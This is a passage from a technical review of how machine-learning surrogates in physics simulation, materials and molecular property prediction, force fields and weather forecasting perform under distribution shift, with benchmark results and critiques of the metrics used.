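Deep CORAL was the safest choice here, because its results hardly depended on how its weight was chosen. It was also part of the best combination in nine of the 13 pairs of task and architecture. It was less safe with PointNet on rolling, where the three ways of choosing its weight without target labels gave errors between 0.364 and 0.469, compared with 0.305 for the unadapted model. Setinek and colleagues found no method or selection rule that was consistently best, and they consider selection arguably as important as adaptation. They identified the best combinations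 in hindsight, using target labels.

Later methods adapt a trained surrogate while it is in use. *SimRA*, the method in *Towards Accurate Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Surrogates*, does this without the original training data, which users often lack. *Test-Time Adaptation of High-Dimensional Simulation Surrogates via D-Optimal Statistics* stores a small set of highly informative statistics from training and uses them to adapt the model and choose its settings. It reports improvements of up to 7% outside the training distribution. That is modest compared with a target error that can be ten times the source error, but the method adds almost no computing time.

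### Eight equations and 25 test conditions

The surrogates in SIMSHIFT predict a final state. Other surrogates predict how a system changes over time, and these can face a different kind of shift. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PhysBiasBench, which tests five architectures in four versions each: one trained from scratch and three of increasing size that the architecture's developers pre-trained on many physical systems. The models see five frames of a simulation and predict the next ten.

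The simulations follow eight equations. Fisher–KPP describes spreading populations, Gray–Scott describes reacting chemicals, and Swift–Hohenberg describes how patterns form. Three others describe fluids (Burgers, Kolmogorov flow and a gradually decaying flow). The last two are the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which produces chaotic behaviour, and the wave equation.

For every equation, Chu and colleagues varied the time scale and the complexity of the starting state, each over five levels. The middle three levels of each are within the training range, and the outer two are outside it. The models trained on only three of the 25 combinations: slow with simple, medium with medium, and fast with complex. The other 22 cover four kinds of shift. Six combine familiar levels in a new way, like a thick, hot slab when the training slabs were either thick and cold or thin and hot. In another six,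 only the time scale is unfamiliar. In six more, only the starting state is, and in the remaining four, both are.

Higher levels of complexity usually add detail to the starting state. For the wave equation, the starting state contains one to five bumps. Kolmogorov flow is an exception, because its levels differ in the pattern of the force that drives the fluid. That force is a term in the equation, so the law itself differs between levels.

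### The same physics at another speed

Chu and colleagues changed the time scale by running each simulation once and then skipping frames. The training data use every second, third or fourth frame, while the two unfamiliar settings use every frame or every fifth frame. The physical process stays the same, but the amount it advances between frames changes.

In the wave equation, for instance, a crest moves 0.64 grid points per original frame. Crests therefore advance by 1.3 to 2.6 points at a time in training, and by either 0.6 or 3.2 points in the test. Someone who knew the equation could handle either case by changing the time step.

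The change in time scale is closer to a covariate shift, because five frames show the speed and a model could in principle work out the right step from them. With a single frame, the time scale would be hidden and the same input could require different predictions, which would be a concept shift. The moved camera in robot manipulation was a similar case.

Chu and colleagues measure relative error, |predicted − true| / |true|, so a prediction of zero everywhere has an error of 100%. They divide a model's error under each condition by its average error under the three training conditions, so a ratio of 1 means no loss of accuracy. The next table shows the results for models trained on equal amounts of the three training conditions, averaged over models and equations.

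| Test conditions | Error | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 22.5% | 1.00 |
| New combination of familiar levels | 28.2% | 2.57 |
| Unfamiliar starting state | 28.7% | 2.55 |
| Unfamiliar time scale | 42.8% | 4.75 |
| Both unfamiliar | 41.9% | 4.75 |

Unfamiliar time scales raised the error much more than unfamiliar starting states did. The ratio reached 7 to 8 in the worst conditions. New combinations of familiar levels raised the error as much as starting states outside the range, so checking each parameter's range separately would have missed a considerable part of the problem. When the time scale was unfamiliar, an unfamiliar starting state added nothing to the average error. This result agrees with the robot experiments by Xie and colleagues, in which the harder of two changes determined the outcome, and disagrees with those by Fei and colleagues.

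The size of the effect depends heavily on how one averages. The error roughly doubled for an unfamiliar time scale, but the average ratio of new error to original error was 4.75. A few cases with tiny errors in training can dominate the average ratio. If one model's error rises from 1% to 9% and another's from 40% to 44%, the ratios are 9 and 1.1, which average about 5, but the average error rises only from 20.5% to 26.5%. The measured median ratios were much lower than the average ratios, at 1.9 for an unfamiliar time scale, 1.3 for an unfamiliar starting state and 1.6 for both.

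For the wave equation, the slower and faster settings both multiplied the error by about nine. Their common feature is that they lie outside the training range. Physical intuition suggests that the slower setting should be easier to predict, because it uses every frame and less changes from one frame to the next. A ranking based on how violently the system moves would have put it among the mildest conditions.

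Changes in time scale and starting state also have no common unit. Both have five numbered levels, but each step in time scale skips another frame, while a step in starting state may add another bump. More extreme starting states might have hurt performance as much as the changes in time scale did. The experiment also did not include models trained on the unfamiliar conditions, so it cannot separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the difficulty of the conditions themselves. Errors even fell under some of the simpler starting states, probably because those are easy for any model.

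### Differences between equations and architectures

The order of the two factors does not hold equally for every equation. An unfamiliar time scale was especially harmful for Fisher–KPP, Swift–Hohenberg and the wave equation. For Gray–Scott, Kolmogorov flow and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, many shifted conditions were about as easy as those in training, or easier. Fisher–KPP was also the easiest equation under familiar conditions, with a median error of 1.1%. Low error under familiar conditions therefore did not indicate robustness, although such a low starting error also makes a high error ratio easier to reach.

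Even under training conditions, different architectures have difficulty with different equations. The next table shows this for the medium-sized pre-trained versions. Each number is a model's error on one equation divided by its average error over all eight.

| Equation | DPOT | GPhyT | MPP | Poseidon | MORPH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher–KPP | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Gray–Scott | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
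| Swift–Hohenberg | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.16 |
| Burgers | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 1.15 | 0.43 |
| Kolmogorov flow | 3.33 | 2.24 | 1.37 | 1.38 | 1.51 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 0.84 | 1.97 | 1.30 | 1.23 | 0.95 |
| Decaying flow | 1.14 | 1.42 | 1.36 | 1.46 | 1.12 |
| Wave | 0.63 | 0.68 | 2.04 | 1.41 | 2.48 |

The difficulty rankings for MPP and Poseidon have a Spearman correlation of 0.90, and those for DPOT and GPhyT 0.81, but those for DPOT and MORPH only 0.14. The wave equation is one of the easier cases for DPOT but by far the hardest for MORPH, whose error of 133% is worse than predicting zero everywhere. A ranking measured on one architecture can therefore range from quite accurate to almost useless when applied to another.

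Each prediction is based partly on earlier predicted frames, so errors also accumulate, at rates that differ between models. Chu and colleagues found that the average error over ten frames was 2.1 times the first-frame error for Poseidon, 4.3 times for DPOT and 9.1 times for MORPH. Across all 160 pairs of model and equation, first-frame error had a correlation of 0.86 with ten-frame error but only 0.04 with the rate of growth. A quick one-step test therefore ranks the cases well by ten-frame error but is a poor guide to how fast the error grows.

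DPOT had the smallest first-frame errors of the five architectures and the largest average ratio under shifted conditions, 8.7. Chu and colleagues describe it as the most sensitive to distribution shift, which is correct for relative losses, but dividing by a very small error exaggerates the difference. A user who cares about absolute error might still prefer DPOT after the shift.

### Pre-training, size and the choice of training data

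Pre-training on other physical systems did not reliably help. For 15 of the 40 pairs of architecture and equation, the pre-trained model did worse than one of the same size trained from scratch, and on average the error rose by 2.3%. Pre-training cut Poseidon's error by 38% on the decaying flow but tripled it on Fisher–KPP. It hurt MPP on six of the eight equations.

Larger models were usually better, but there were many exceptions. The largest of the three pre-trained sizes was the best in 23 of the 40 pairs. A quarter of the results for medium and large models were worse than those for the small one. On the wave equation, the error of MORPH's medium version was half again as high as the small version's, while the large version's was about a third lower than the small version's.

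For unfamiliar time scales, alone or together with an unfamiliar starting state, the average ratio was 3.2 for models trained from scratch, 4.2 for small pre-trained models and 6.3 for large ones. According to Chu and colleagues, pre-trained and larger models often improved more under familiar conditions than under shifted ones, which raises the ratio even when both errors fall. The higher ratios therefore don't necessarily mean that pre-training and size made the models more fragile.

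The same problem affects their comparison of training data. They prepared three mixtures of equal size, one weighted toward the simple condition, one balanced across all three conditions, and one weighted toward the complex condition. Moving from the simple to the complex mixture reduced the error for unfamiliar time scales from 43.6% to 42.4%, while the average ratio rose from 4.33 to 4.98. The transfer loss barely changed, at 19.6 percentage points with the simple mixture, 20.3 with the balanced one and 20.0 with the complex one. Changing the mixture mostly reduced errors for some simulations while increasing them for others. Compared with the balanced mixture, the complex one reduced the error by 9.5% for fast, complex simulations and increased it by 7.6% for slow, simple ones.

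Chu and colleagues infer that more data and larger models are not enough, and that models need better ways of learning transferable physics. Their results on model size and pre-training give this some support, but their results on training data do not, because all three training mixtures contain the same three conditions in different proportions. None includes a new time scale or a new combination of levels, so the training coverage hardly changed. In the robot experiments, the losses shrank when the training data included new camera positions or many more environments. A corresponding test here would add training sequences that use every frame and every fifth frame, then test the model on sequences that use every sixth.

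## Materials and molecules: held-out groups that turn out easy

Chemists looking for a better battery material or catalyst need predictions for substances that nobody has made yet. To test a model's ability to make them, researchers hold out a whole group of materials, such as every compound that contains magnesium, and train the model on the rest. Most models performed adequately on most of these tests, even though a missing element sounds like a severe shift. Physical intuition had worked well enough for the experts in hot rolling, but here it made most groups seem harder than they were and gave little warning of the few on which models failed.

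### How a model predicts a material's energy

A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in every direction. Its formation energy is its energy minus that of the same elements in pure form, usually given in electronvolts (eV) per atom. A strongly negative value means the elements release a lot of energy when they combine, which suggests the material may be stable. Density functional theory, an approximate way of solving the equations of quantum mechanics, can calculate this value but is too slow for screening millions of candidates, so models learn from databases of earlier calculations. As with the learned simulators, the same equations produce every label, so holding out a group is a covariate shift.

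Whether a model can handle a new element depends largely on how its inputs represent elements. One-hot encoding gives each element its own column and marks whether the material contains it. If no training material contains magnesium, that column holds only zeros, and the model learns nothing about magnesium's effect. A physical encoding describes each element by properties such as its size and its electronegativity, which is how strongly its atoms attract electrons. Magnesium's electronegativity is 1.31, between calcium's 1.00 and beryllium's 1.57, so a model trained on compounds of those two can interpolate.

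In another example, from *ElemNet* (2018), the training data contain no compound of titanium with oxygen. A model given physical features could still infer that the charges in TiO₂ balance, and that the two elements in Ti₂O₃ differ in electronegativity about as much as those in Al₂O₃. Fu, Omee and Hu (2024), in *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction*, found that predictions for unfamiliar materials were significantly better with physical encoding than with one-hot encoding.

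Models also need the positions of the atoms. Many use a graph neural network, which treats atoms as nodes, connects neighbours, and passes information along the connections. ALIGNN, a widely used example, also uses the angles between bonds.

### More than 700 held-out groups

Li, Rubungo and colleagues ran over 700 such tests for *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2025). They held out all materials containing a particular element, or any element from one row (period) or column (group) of the periodic table. They also held out materials by symmetry, meaning the rotations, reflections and shifts that leave a crystal unchanged. Crystallographers sort these symmetries into 230 space groups, which belong to 32 point groups and seven crystal systems. Every test set had at least 200 materials.

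Li and colleagues took materials from three databases: JARVIS with 76,000 entries, the Materials Project with 146,000, and the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD) with about a million. They compared five models. Two, a random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees and use 273 numerical features of composition and structure. The others included ALIGNN, a neural network that uses the electron density around each atom, and LLM-Prop, a language model that takes a written description of the crystal as input.

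The main measure was R², which Li and colleagues calculated directly from the predictions instead of from a fitted line:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true energy, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average energy in the test set. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. With one element missing from the Materials Project, R² stayed above 0.95 in 85% of the tests for ALIGNN and 68% for XGBoost.

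This threshold is lenient compared with ALIGNN's score of 0.996 on familiar materials. ALIGNN left 0.4% of the variation unexplained there, but a test counts as a success with up to 5% unexplained. If the energies in both sets are equally spread out, ALIGNN's typical error could be 3.5 times as large in a test that still counts as a success. The 85% therefore means that ALIGNN remained useful for most missing elements, but it is a poor measure of how much accuracy was lost in the transfer.

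Removing whole rows of the periodic table was harder, but ALIGNN still scored between 0.95 and 0.97 when trained without the fourth, fifth or sixth period. Removing a space group mattered even less, with ALIGNN's R² above 0.95 for every missing group and above 0.98 for 88% of them. Only triclinic crystals, which have almost no symmetry and more varied structures, were somewhat harder for the models.

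### Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen

The worst results came from three nonmetals. In the Materials Project, R² was negative for hydrogen and fluorine, so always predicting the average energy would have been more accurate. Part of this failure was common to all five models, which predicted energies that were too high for compounds of both elements.

ALIGNN's errors were quite regular. Its predictions correlated linearly with the true energies, at 0.7 for hydrogen compounds and 0.9 for oxygen compounds, so they could still help rank candidates. The best straight-line correction gives an R² equal to the square of the correlation, 0.81 for oxygen but only 0.49 for hydrogen. Fitting that line requires some labelled compounds containing the element left out of training.

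Nobody has found a simple rule that would have singled out these three elements. Training-set size correlated only weakly with performance (Spearman coefficient −0.2), although removing oxygen, which occurs in many materials, does shrink the training set considerably. Electronegativity doesn't separate the three from the rest either. Fluorine and oxygen are the two most electronegative elements, but hydrogen is in the middle of the scale, and ALIGNN scored above 0.96 on sulfur, chlorine and bromine, which are also strongly electronegative. It did equally well on caesium, which is near a corner of the periodic table, where one might expect extrapolation to fail.

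To find out whether the problem was chemical or structural, Li and colleagues trained a second XGBoost model to predict the errors of the first. They then used SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value, to divide each correction between composition and structure features. For hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, composition accounted for much more of the correction than structure did. Its contribution was also much larger than it was for chlorine. The errors on these compounds arose mainly because their chemistry followed trends that the models could not infer from other elements.

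### Why most held-out groups are easy

A tiny change in a crystal's structure can change its symmetry label. If the crystal's repeating unit is a cube with edges of 4.00 ångströms, stretching one edge to 4.02, a change of half a percent, makes the crystal tetragonal. A training set without any cubic crystals can therefore still contain near copies of them.

Li and colleagues tried to remove these near copies by grouping crystals that resemble the same prototype, whatever their exact symmetry. The tests were still mostly easy. ALIGNN and the electron-density network scored above 0.95 for every prototype except Heusler-like alloys, for which ALIGNN scored 0.86.

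Physical encoding of the elements explains why missing elements turn out to be easy, and LLM-Prop lacks it. Language models treat an element's symbol as a word, much like one-hot encoding, so LLM-Prop starts without the information that magnesium resembles calcium. On familiar materials from the Materials Project it was more accurate than both tree models, but it was the worst of the five models in most tests with a missing element. It did much better when a symmetry was missing. A ranking of shifts measured on LLM-Prop would therefore have exaggerated how hard new elements are for the other models.

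The encoding can work with little data. Li and colleagues made a dataset of about 1,200 structures containing only the six metals from chromium to copper. When one metal was left out of training, XGBoost's R² on structures with that metal ranged from 0.87 for copper to 0.93 for iron, compared with 0.93 on familiar materials.

The best model also depended on the type of test. When a symmetry was missing from the training data, the models ranked in nearly the same order as on familiar materials. When hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen was missing, the random forest was best or second best, although it was the weakest model on familiar materials. A forest averages energies from its training data, so it can't predict a value outside their range, which may have limited its errors. ALIGNN did better than the tree models when a single element from groups 3 to 5 was missing, but worse when the whole group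 was missing.

### Measuring how much of a group the training data cover

If most of these tests only require interpolation, an estimate of training coverage should distinguish the easy groups from the hard ones. Li and colleagues took each material's internal representation in the model and compressed it to a point on a flat map with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together. They then estimated how densely the training materials fill the map around each test material x:

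density(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ),

where the xᵢ are the n training materials and K is a small bell-shaped bump. A test material counts as covered if this density is at least 0.001.

| Held-out materials | Database and model | Share covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing magnesium | JARVIS, ALIGNN | 76% | Good overall, much lower for the uncovered 24% |
| Containing any element of the fifth period | Materials Project, XGBoost | 93% | Good |
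| Made of five or more elements | Materials Project, ALIGNN | 92% | Better than on familiar materials |
| Containing oxygen | JARVIS, ALIGNN | 13% | R² above 0.9 if covered, close to 0 if not |
| Containing hydrogen | OQMD, ALIGNN | 13% | R² of 0.8 if covered, poor if not |

The oxygen row is the most convincing, because the density separated good predictions from bad ones within a single held-out group. The calculation also requires no energies for the new materials, so it could produce a ranking in advance for a particular trained model. But it is a rough guide, because a two-dimensional map distorts distances between high-dimensional representations, researchers must choose the threshold, and Li and colleagues found that density and error were only loosely related for individual materials.

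The row with five or more elements relates to a well-known claim. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023) reported that large networks trained on enough data had emergent abilities outside their training distribution, including for crystals with more than four elements. The coverage analysis suggests a more modest explanation, that interactions among five elements are largely combinations of interactions already present in the simpler compounds used for training. Li and colleagues also found that enlarging the training set did not produce the sudden improvement that "emergent" usually means.

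### More training data made the hard cases worse

Adding training data, a common response to poor accuracy, reduced error on some held-out groups and increased it on others. ALIGNN's error on compounds with five or more elements fell steadily as the training set grew. Its error on fluorine compounds rose as the training set grew from 100 to 100,000 materials. On hydrogen compounds, the error first fell and then rose. In OQMD, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million materials made the error on hydrogen compounds five times as large.

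None of the added materials contained hydrogen, so they improved predictions for familiar chemistry without covering hydrogen compounds. ALIGNN's errors on hydrogen compounds were centred near zero when it was trained on only 1% of the OQMD data, but with more data its predictions shifted upwards and the errors spread out. The network had presumably learned the trends of other elements more precisely and applied them where they do not hold, but Li and colleagues leave the cause open.

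Longer training had a similar effect. When XGBoost trained without fluorine compounds, its error on them fell for about 20 rounds and then kept rising, while its error on familiar materials continued to fall. The digit experiments by Zhao and colleagues showed the same pattern.

### Rules that may select no real shift

*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) applied 15 rules, six based on composition and nine on structure, to five materials datasets. Each rule divides a dataset in two, for instance into materials with and without nitrogen. The larger part is the source and the smaller part is the target. The paper tested four graph networks, which gave 264 combinations of dataset, network and rule after very small targets were removed. The error was higher on the target than on the source in only 153 of them (58%).

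Some of the targets hardly differ from the source in composition. Yu and colleagues described each material by 132 statistics of its elements, such as their average electronegativity, and measured the distance between the average source material and the average target material. In several cases, the "shifted" set of highly symmetric crystals was closer to the source average than a random sample of the source. They explain that such crystals lie near the centre of the data, so holding them out selects typical materials.

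The following table gives ALIGNN's errors for two measures of stiffness, the shear modulus (resistance to a change of shape) and the bulk modulus (resistance to compression). Each dataset has 10,987 materials, and the errors are on a logarithmic scale.

| Rule | Shear modulus, source → target | Bulk modulus, source → target |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a halogen | 0.071 → 0.266 | 0.060 → 0.059 |
| Contains oxygen | 0.071 → 0.150 | 0.065 → 0.063 |
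| Contains nitrogen | 0.076 → 0.072 | 0.062 → 0.064 |
| Cubic | 0.068 → 0.119 | 0.063 → 0.064 |
| High symmetry | 0.083 → 0.081 | 0.063 → 0.064 |

With the halogen rule, the typical error in the shear modulus grew from about 18% to 85%, while the error in the bulk modulus did not change. Taken at face value, these results mean that a shift's difficulty depends on the property being predicted, even for the same network and rule. Yu and colleagues argue that the bulk modulus depends mostly on density and average bond stiffness, so a network can predict it without capturing the details that distinguish the two sets.

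Two results give reason to be cautious about this explanation. For the bulk modulus, a classifier trained on the correct answers could not tell source from target by the network's internal representation under any of the rules used to divide the data, yet a network probably retains some trace of whether a material contains oxygen. The last two rows are also hard to reconcile. The published definitions of "cubic" and "high symmetry" both cover space groups 195 to 230, so both rules should select the same crystals. But across the four networks, the error in the shear modulus rose by 40% to 75% with the first rule and changed by at most 3% with the second. If some of the sets are nearly random samples, that would explain why they are easy and why they lie close to the source average.

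*MOOD* mainly tested 15 methods that use a trained network's internal representation to flag unfamiliar inputs. The best method ranked a random target material as less familiar than a random source material 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is consistent with the coverage analysis by Li and colleagues, since a material inside the training coverage should look familiar. In the 153 cases where the error did rise, the best method recognised the target more easily when the rise was larger, and this relationship explained 45% of the variation.

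### Splits by local atomic environment

If familiar labels produce easy tests, researchers can instead group materials by similarity in a mathematical description and hold out one cluster at a time. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of this kind called SOAP-LOCO. SOAP describes how neighbouring atoms surround each atom. The method combines these descriptions for each element in a material, then uses the results to sort the materials into clusters.

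Tan and colleagues compared it with five older ways of splitting the data, which use a description of the whole crystal. The table includes two of these, one that also holds out clusters and one that picks 50 single materials from sparsely populated regions. The numbers are average target errors for 12 graph networks, in different units for each property.

| Property | Clusters by whole crystal | Isolated materials | Clusters by local environment |
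|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.544 | 1.572 | 0.300 |
| Shear modulus | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.159 |
| Formation energy of perovskites | 0.134 | 0.063 | 0.158 |
| Band gap | 0.486 | Not tested | 0.669 |
| Energy to peel off a layer | 46 | 59 | 65 |
| Superconducting temperature | 14.1 | 7.0 | 76.4 |

Holding out clusters defined by local environment gave the largest errors for five of the six properties. This makes physical sense because a graph network predicts from each atom's surroundings, and holding out a cluster removes a whole type of surroundings from the training data.

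But the comparison favours the new method. For most datasets, Tan and colleagues chose its number of clusters by looking for the largest error, while most of the older splits used a fixed 50. The perovskites had only five clusters, so each test removed a large part of the data from training. The new splits are hard partly because Tan and colleagues used measured errors to select them, as was also done for the difficulty levels in the robot benchmark LIBERO-Plus. The table also omits errors on familiar materials, so readers can't tell whether some targets are hard for any model.

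The order of difficulty did not carry over reliably between properties. Across all six ways of splitting the data, the Spearman correlation between the orders for the shear modulus and the perovskites was 0.83. It was 0.26 between the refractive index and the shear modulus, and 0.03 between the refractive index and the perovskites. For the refractive index, clusters by local environment were among the easiest tests, and isolated materials caused by far the largest errors. The networks also differed widely on the same test. For the perovskites with clusters by local environment, ALIGNN had an error of 0.046, while DimeNet++, another graph network, had an error of 0.729.

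### Three ways in which a molecule can be unusual

Chemists also simulate how molecules move. A machine-learned force field predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom, and the simulation uses the forces to compute where the atoms go next. If errors in the forces accumulate, the simulated molecule can fall apart.

Kreiman and Krishnapriyan (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Distribution Shifts For Machine Learning Force Fields*, classify shifts by what is unusual about the molecule instead of holding out a named group:

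- Atomic features: the molecule has an unusual size or mixture of elements. It may have 91 atoms when most training molecules are small.
- Force norm: the forces are unusually strong or weak. For example, two hydrogen atoms pushed close together repel each other strongly.
- Connectivity: the atoms have an unusual pattern of neighbours, such as a ring when the training molecules were open chains.

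Size and composition are easy to read off. For connectivity, the force field connects any two atoms closer than a fixed cutoff radius. With A as the table of connections and D as the number of neighbours of each atom, Kreiman and Krishnapriyan compute the normalised graph Laplacian,

L = I − D^(−½) A D^(−½),

and compare its eigenvalues λₖ with the average eigenvalues λ̄ₖ of the training molecules:

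distance = Σₖ (λ̄ₖ − λₖ)².

Three atoms in a chain have the eigenvalues 0, 1 and 2, while three atoms all connected to one another have 0, 1.5 and 1.5. The distance between the two patterns is 0² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

A molecule counts as shifted if its force norm, size or connectivity is more than one standard deviation from the training average. This gives the three shifts a common unit, which changes of camera and lighting lacked. The threshold is low, since about a third of the training data would also count as shifted if the values were normally distributed.

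Kreiman and Krishnapriyan tested four large force fields, trained on between 951,000 and more than 100 million structures. Errors in the predicted forces were two to ten times as large on shifted molecules. One, MACE-MP, had no separate test set because its developers had trained it on all the available data. Its errors still rose for unusual forces, so a structure can be hard even for a model trained on it, because similar structures are rare in the training data.

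To study one shift at a time, they tested MACE-OFF, a force field for organic molecules, on 10,000 new molecules and excluded those that were unusual in the other two respects. For all three shifts, the error rose with distance from the training data, whether forces were weaker or stronger and whether molecules were smaller or larger. A chemist might have ranked small, relaxed molecules among the easiest cases, much as one would have expected the slow waves in PhysBiasBench to be easy.

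### What refinement at test time recovers

Radius refinement is a proposed remedy for connectivity shifts. For each new molecule, the software tries ten cutoff radii and keeps the one that gives eigenvalues closest to the training average. For instance, if the training molecules are fully connected, a larger radius can join the two ends of a three-atom chain so that it is fully connected too. The method requires no reference calculations or retraining.

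The average benefit was small. MACE-OFF's force error on the 10,000 molecules fell from 26.75 to 26.0 meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström). The error fell much more for a few molecules, in one case from 875 to 374. The errors of JMP, a much larger force field, changed by less than 1% on another dataset. Connectivity may cause only a small part of the loss, or changing the radius may often fail to correct it. For some molecules, the connections stay the same unless the radius becomes very small.

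Test-time training uses a network with shared layers and two outputs. One output is trained to predict forces from an approximate method that takes little compute, and the other to predict forces from quantum-mechanical calculations. For a new molecule, the approximate method computes the forces, and training adjusts the shared layers until the first output matches them. The second output then gives the actual prediction. This helps if the adjustment also makes the shared layers more useful for the second output.

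Kreiman and Krishnapriyan prove for a linear model that this happens for at least some inputs. Their proof uses atoms so close together that the model underestimates both the quickly computed energy and the true one, so the proof does not guarantee an improvement for ordinary molecules. The next table gives their measured force errors in meV/Å. For the last three rows, the model was trained only on arrangements with weak forces, then tested on arrangements of the same molecule with strong forces.

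| Test | Familiar data | Shifted, before | Shifted, after | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 new molecules | 12.9 | 22.9 | 19.9 | 30% |
| Strong forces, a small peptide | 11.6 | 36.8 | 26.5 | 41% |
| Strong forces, the sugar stachyose | 11.7 | 24.2 | 19.0 | 42% |
| Strong forces, a carbon cage and its "catcher" | 8.7 | 16.4 | 12.7 | 48% |

Test-time training recovered between a third and half of most losses. But the low-compute method was itself a small model, which in the first row needed about 20 labelled examples of each new molecule, so the adaptation partly depended on target labels. With a general approximation that needs no such examples, another network's error on the new molecules fell from 78.3 to 56.6.

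The new molecules were not inherently harder. When the network also trained on half of the new data, its error on them fell to 12.9, the level for familiar molecules. With test-time training first, 5% of the new data was enough. The experiment with strong forces has no such check, so some of the loss of accuracy there could arise because larger forces leave room for larger errors.

In the most extreme test, a network was trained on aspirin, benzene and uracil, then used to simulate toluene and naphthalene. Without adaptation, the molecules became unstable in less than a picosecond (a trillionth of a second). After adaptation, in simulations that should conserve energy, toluene stayed stable for the full 100 picoseconds and naphthalene for an average of 43.

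### Whether these causes predict failure better than held-out groups

The name of a held-out group is a weak predictor of failure. "New element" covers both magnesium, which was easy, and hydrogen, which was not, and "new symmetry" can mean a cube stretched by half a percent. The three molecular shifts have the advantage of measuring how far a molecule is from the training data, and the error rises with that distance. The density estimate by Li and colleagues has the same advantage. Both approaches measure distance in a way that is relevant to the model, while an element's name or a symmetry label reflects that distance only by chance.

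Even so, the classification does not reliably rank shifts by difficulty in advance. Force norms are part of what the model is supposed to predict, so measuring them exactly requires the compute-intensive calculation that the model was meant to replace. Connectivity depends on the cutoff radius, which is a model setting, not a property of the molecule. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan did not compare their three measures with held-out elements on the same molecules, and nobody else seems to have done so.

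Held-out elements can be hard for force fields too. *Transfer Learning from Homogeneous to Heterogeneous* (2026) describes a force field for molybdenum alloys with small amounts of other metals added. When the training data did not include the added metal, the average energy error was 77 meV per atom. When the data included some examples with that metal, the average fell to 20 meV per atom, although the error for chromium was still 136.

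Whether an error of 77 meV per atom is a failure depends on what the predictions are used for. On familiar materials in the Materials Project, XGBoost had an average error of 78 meV per atom but still reached an R² of 0.979, because energies vary so widely across that database. An error of that size could hide the much smaller energy differences between two similar alloys.

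## Weather forecasting: storms stronger than any in the training data

In the materials tests, a missing element was usually easy when the training data contained chemically similar ones. Something similar may be true of storms. A storm can be the worst on record for one coast but resemble earlier storms on other coasts, or it can be stronger than any in the archive. Whether learned weather models can forecast such storms depends on whether the forecast is for path, strength or rain.

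### Learning from past weather

Traditional weather models solve the equations of physics for air, heat and moisture. Learned weather models are neural networks trained on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Most developers use ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and train on about four decades of it, starting in 1979. The network receives temperature, wind, pressure and other quantities at every point of a global grid and predicts their values, typically six hours later. Training reduces the difference between this prediction and ERA5. For a five-day forecast, the network makes 20 six-hour predictions in sequence, using each as input for the next. Because the step length is fixed, the time-scale shifts that degraded performance most in PhysBiasBench do not occur here.

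A strong storm obeys the same physics as a weak one, which makes it a covariate shift.

### New to a region or new to the world

*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a model could forecast an event without precedent in its region. In extrapolation, the model generalises from weaker events to a strength absent from its training data. In translocation, it uses what it learned from equally strong or stronger events in other regions.

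The distinction implies that storms of a strength already recorded in the region should be easiest to forecast, storms of a strength recorded only in other regions should be harder, and storms stronger than any in the global archive should be hardest.

Translocation is just interpolation if a model treats all regions alike. But a network could learn one rule for the Atlantic and another for the Pacific, because the inputs indirectly reveal the location, for instance through the terrain.

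### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this order in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025) by removing storms from the training data. They measured a cyclone's strength by its lowest sea-level air pressure, where lower means stronger. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds roughly to Categories 3 to 5 on the hurricane scale, and below 970 hPa to Category 5.

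The experiment used FourCastNet, a learned model from 2022, and five versions of the data from 1979 to 2015. One version left out every moment with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa, which removed a quarter of the data. To match its size, a control version also left out a quarter of the data but kept all the strong storms. For each version, the researchers trained five networks from different random starting points. They then used the networks to forecast the 20 Category 5 storms in ERA5 from 2018 to 2023, starting from 51 slightly different initial states for each storm.

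| Training data | Strong storms left | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All | Fairly good, somewhat too weak |
| Random quarter removed | All | About the same |
| No strong storms in the North Atlantic | About nine tenths | Atlantic storms strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |
| No strong storms in the western Pacific | About half | Pacific storms strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |
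| No strong tropical storms | None | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |

The model trained without strong storms made reasonably good forecasts for about a day. Once the real pressure approached 988 hPa, the forecast storms almost stopped strengthening, and their pressures ended about 10 hPa or more above the real ones. When a forecast began after the storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, the model weakened the storm towards the strengths in its training data.

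In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in a day. Almost all 255 forecasts from the complete version and the control reached Category 5, though about a day late. The networks trained without strong storms predicted that Lee's pressure would stay above 980 hPa for all five days, so a forecaster using them would have expected a Category 3 hurricane.

The networks whose training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean did much better, although usually not as well as those trained on the complete data. The two groups did about equally well on three of the 13 storms in the western Pacific. The remaining gap may be partly due to the first group having fewer strong storms to learn from. For intensity, the measured order of difficulty matched the implied order.

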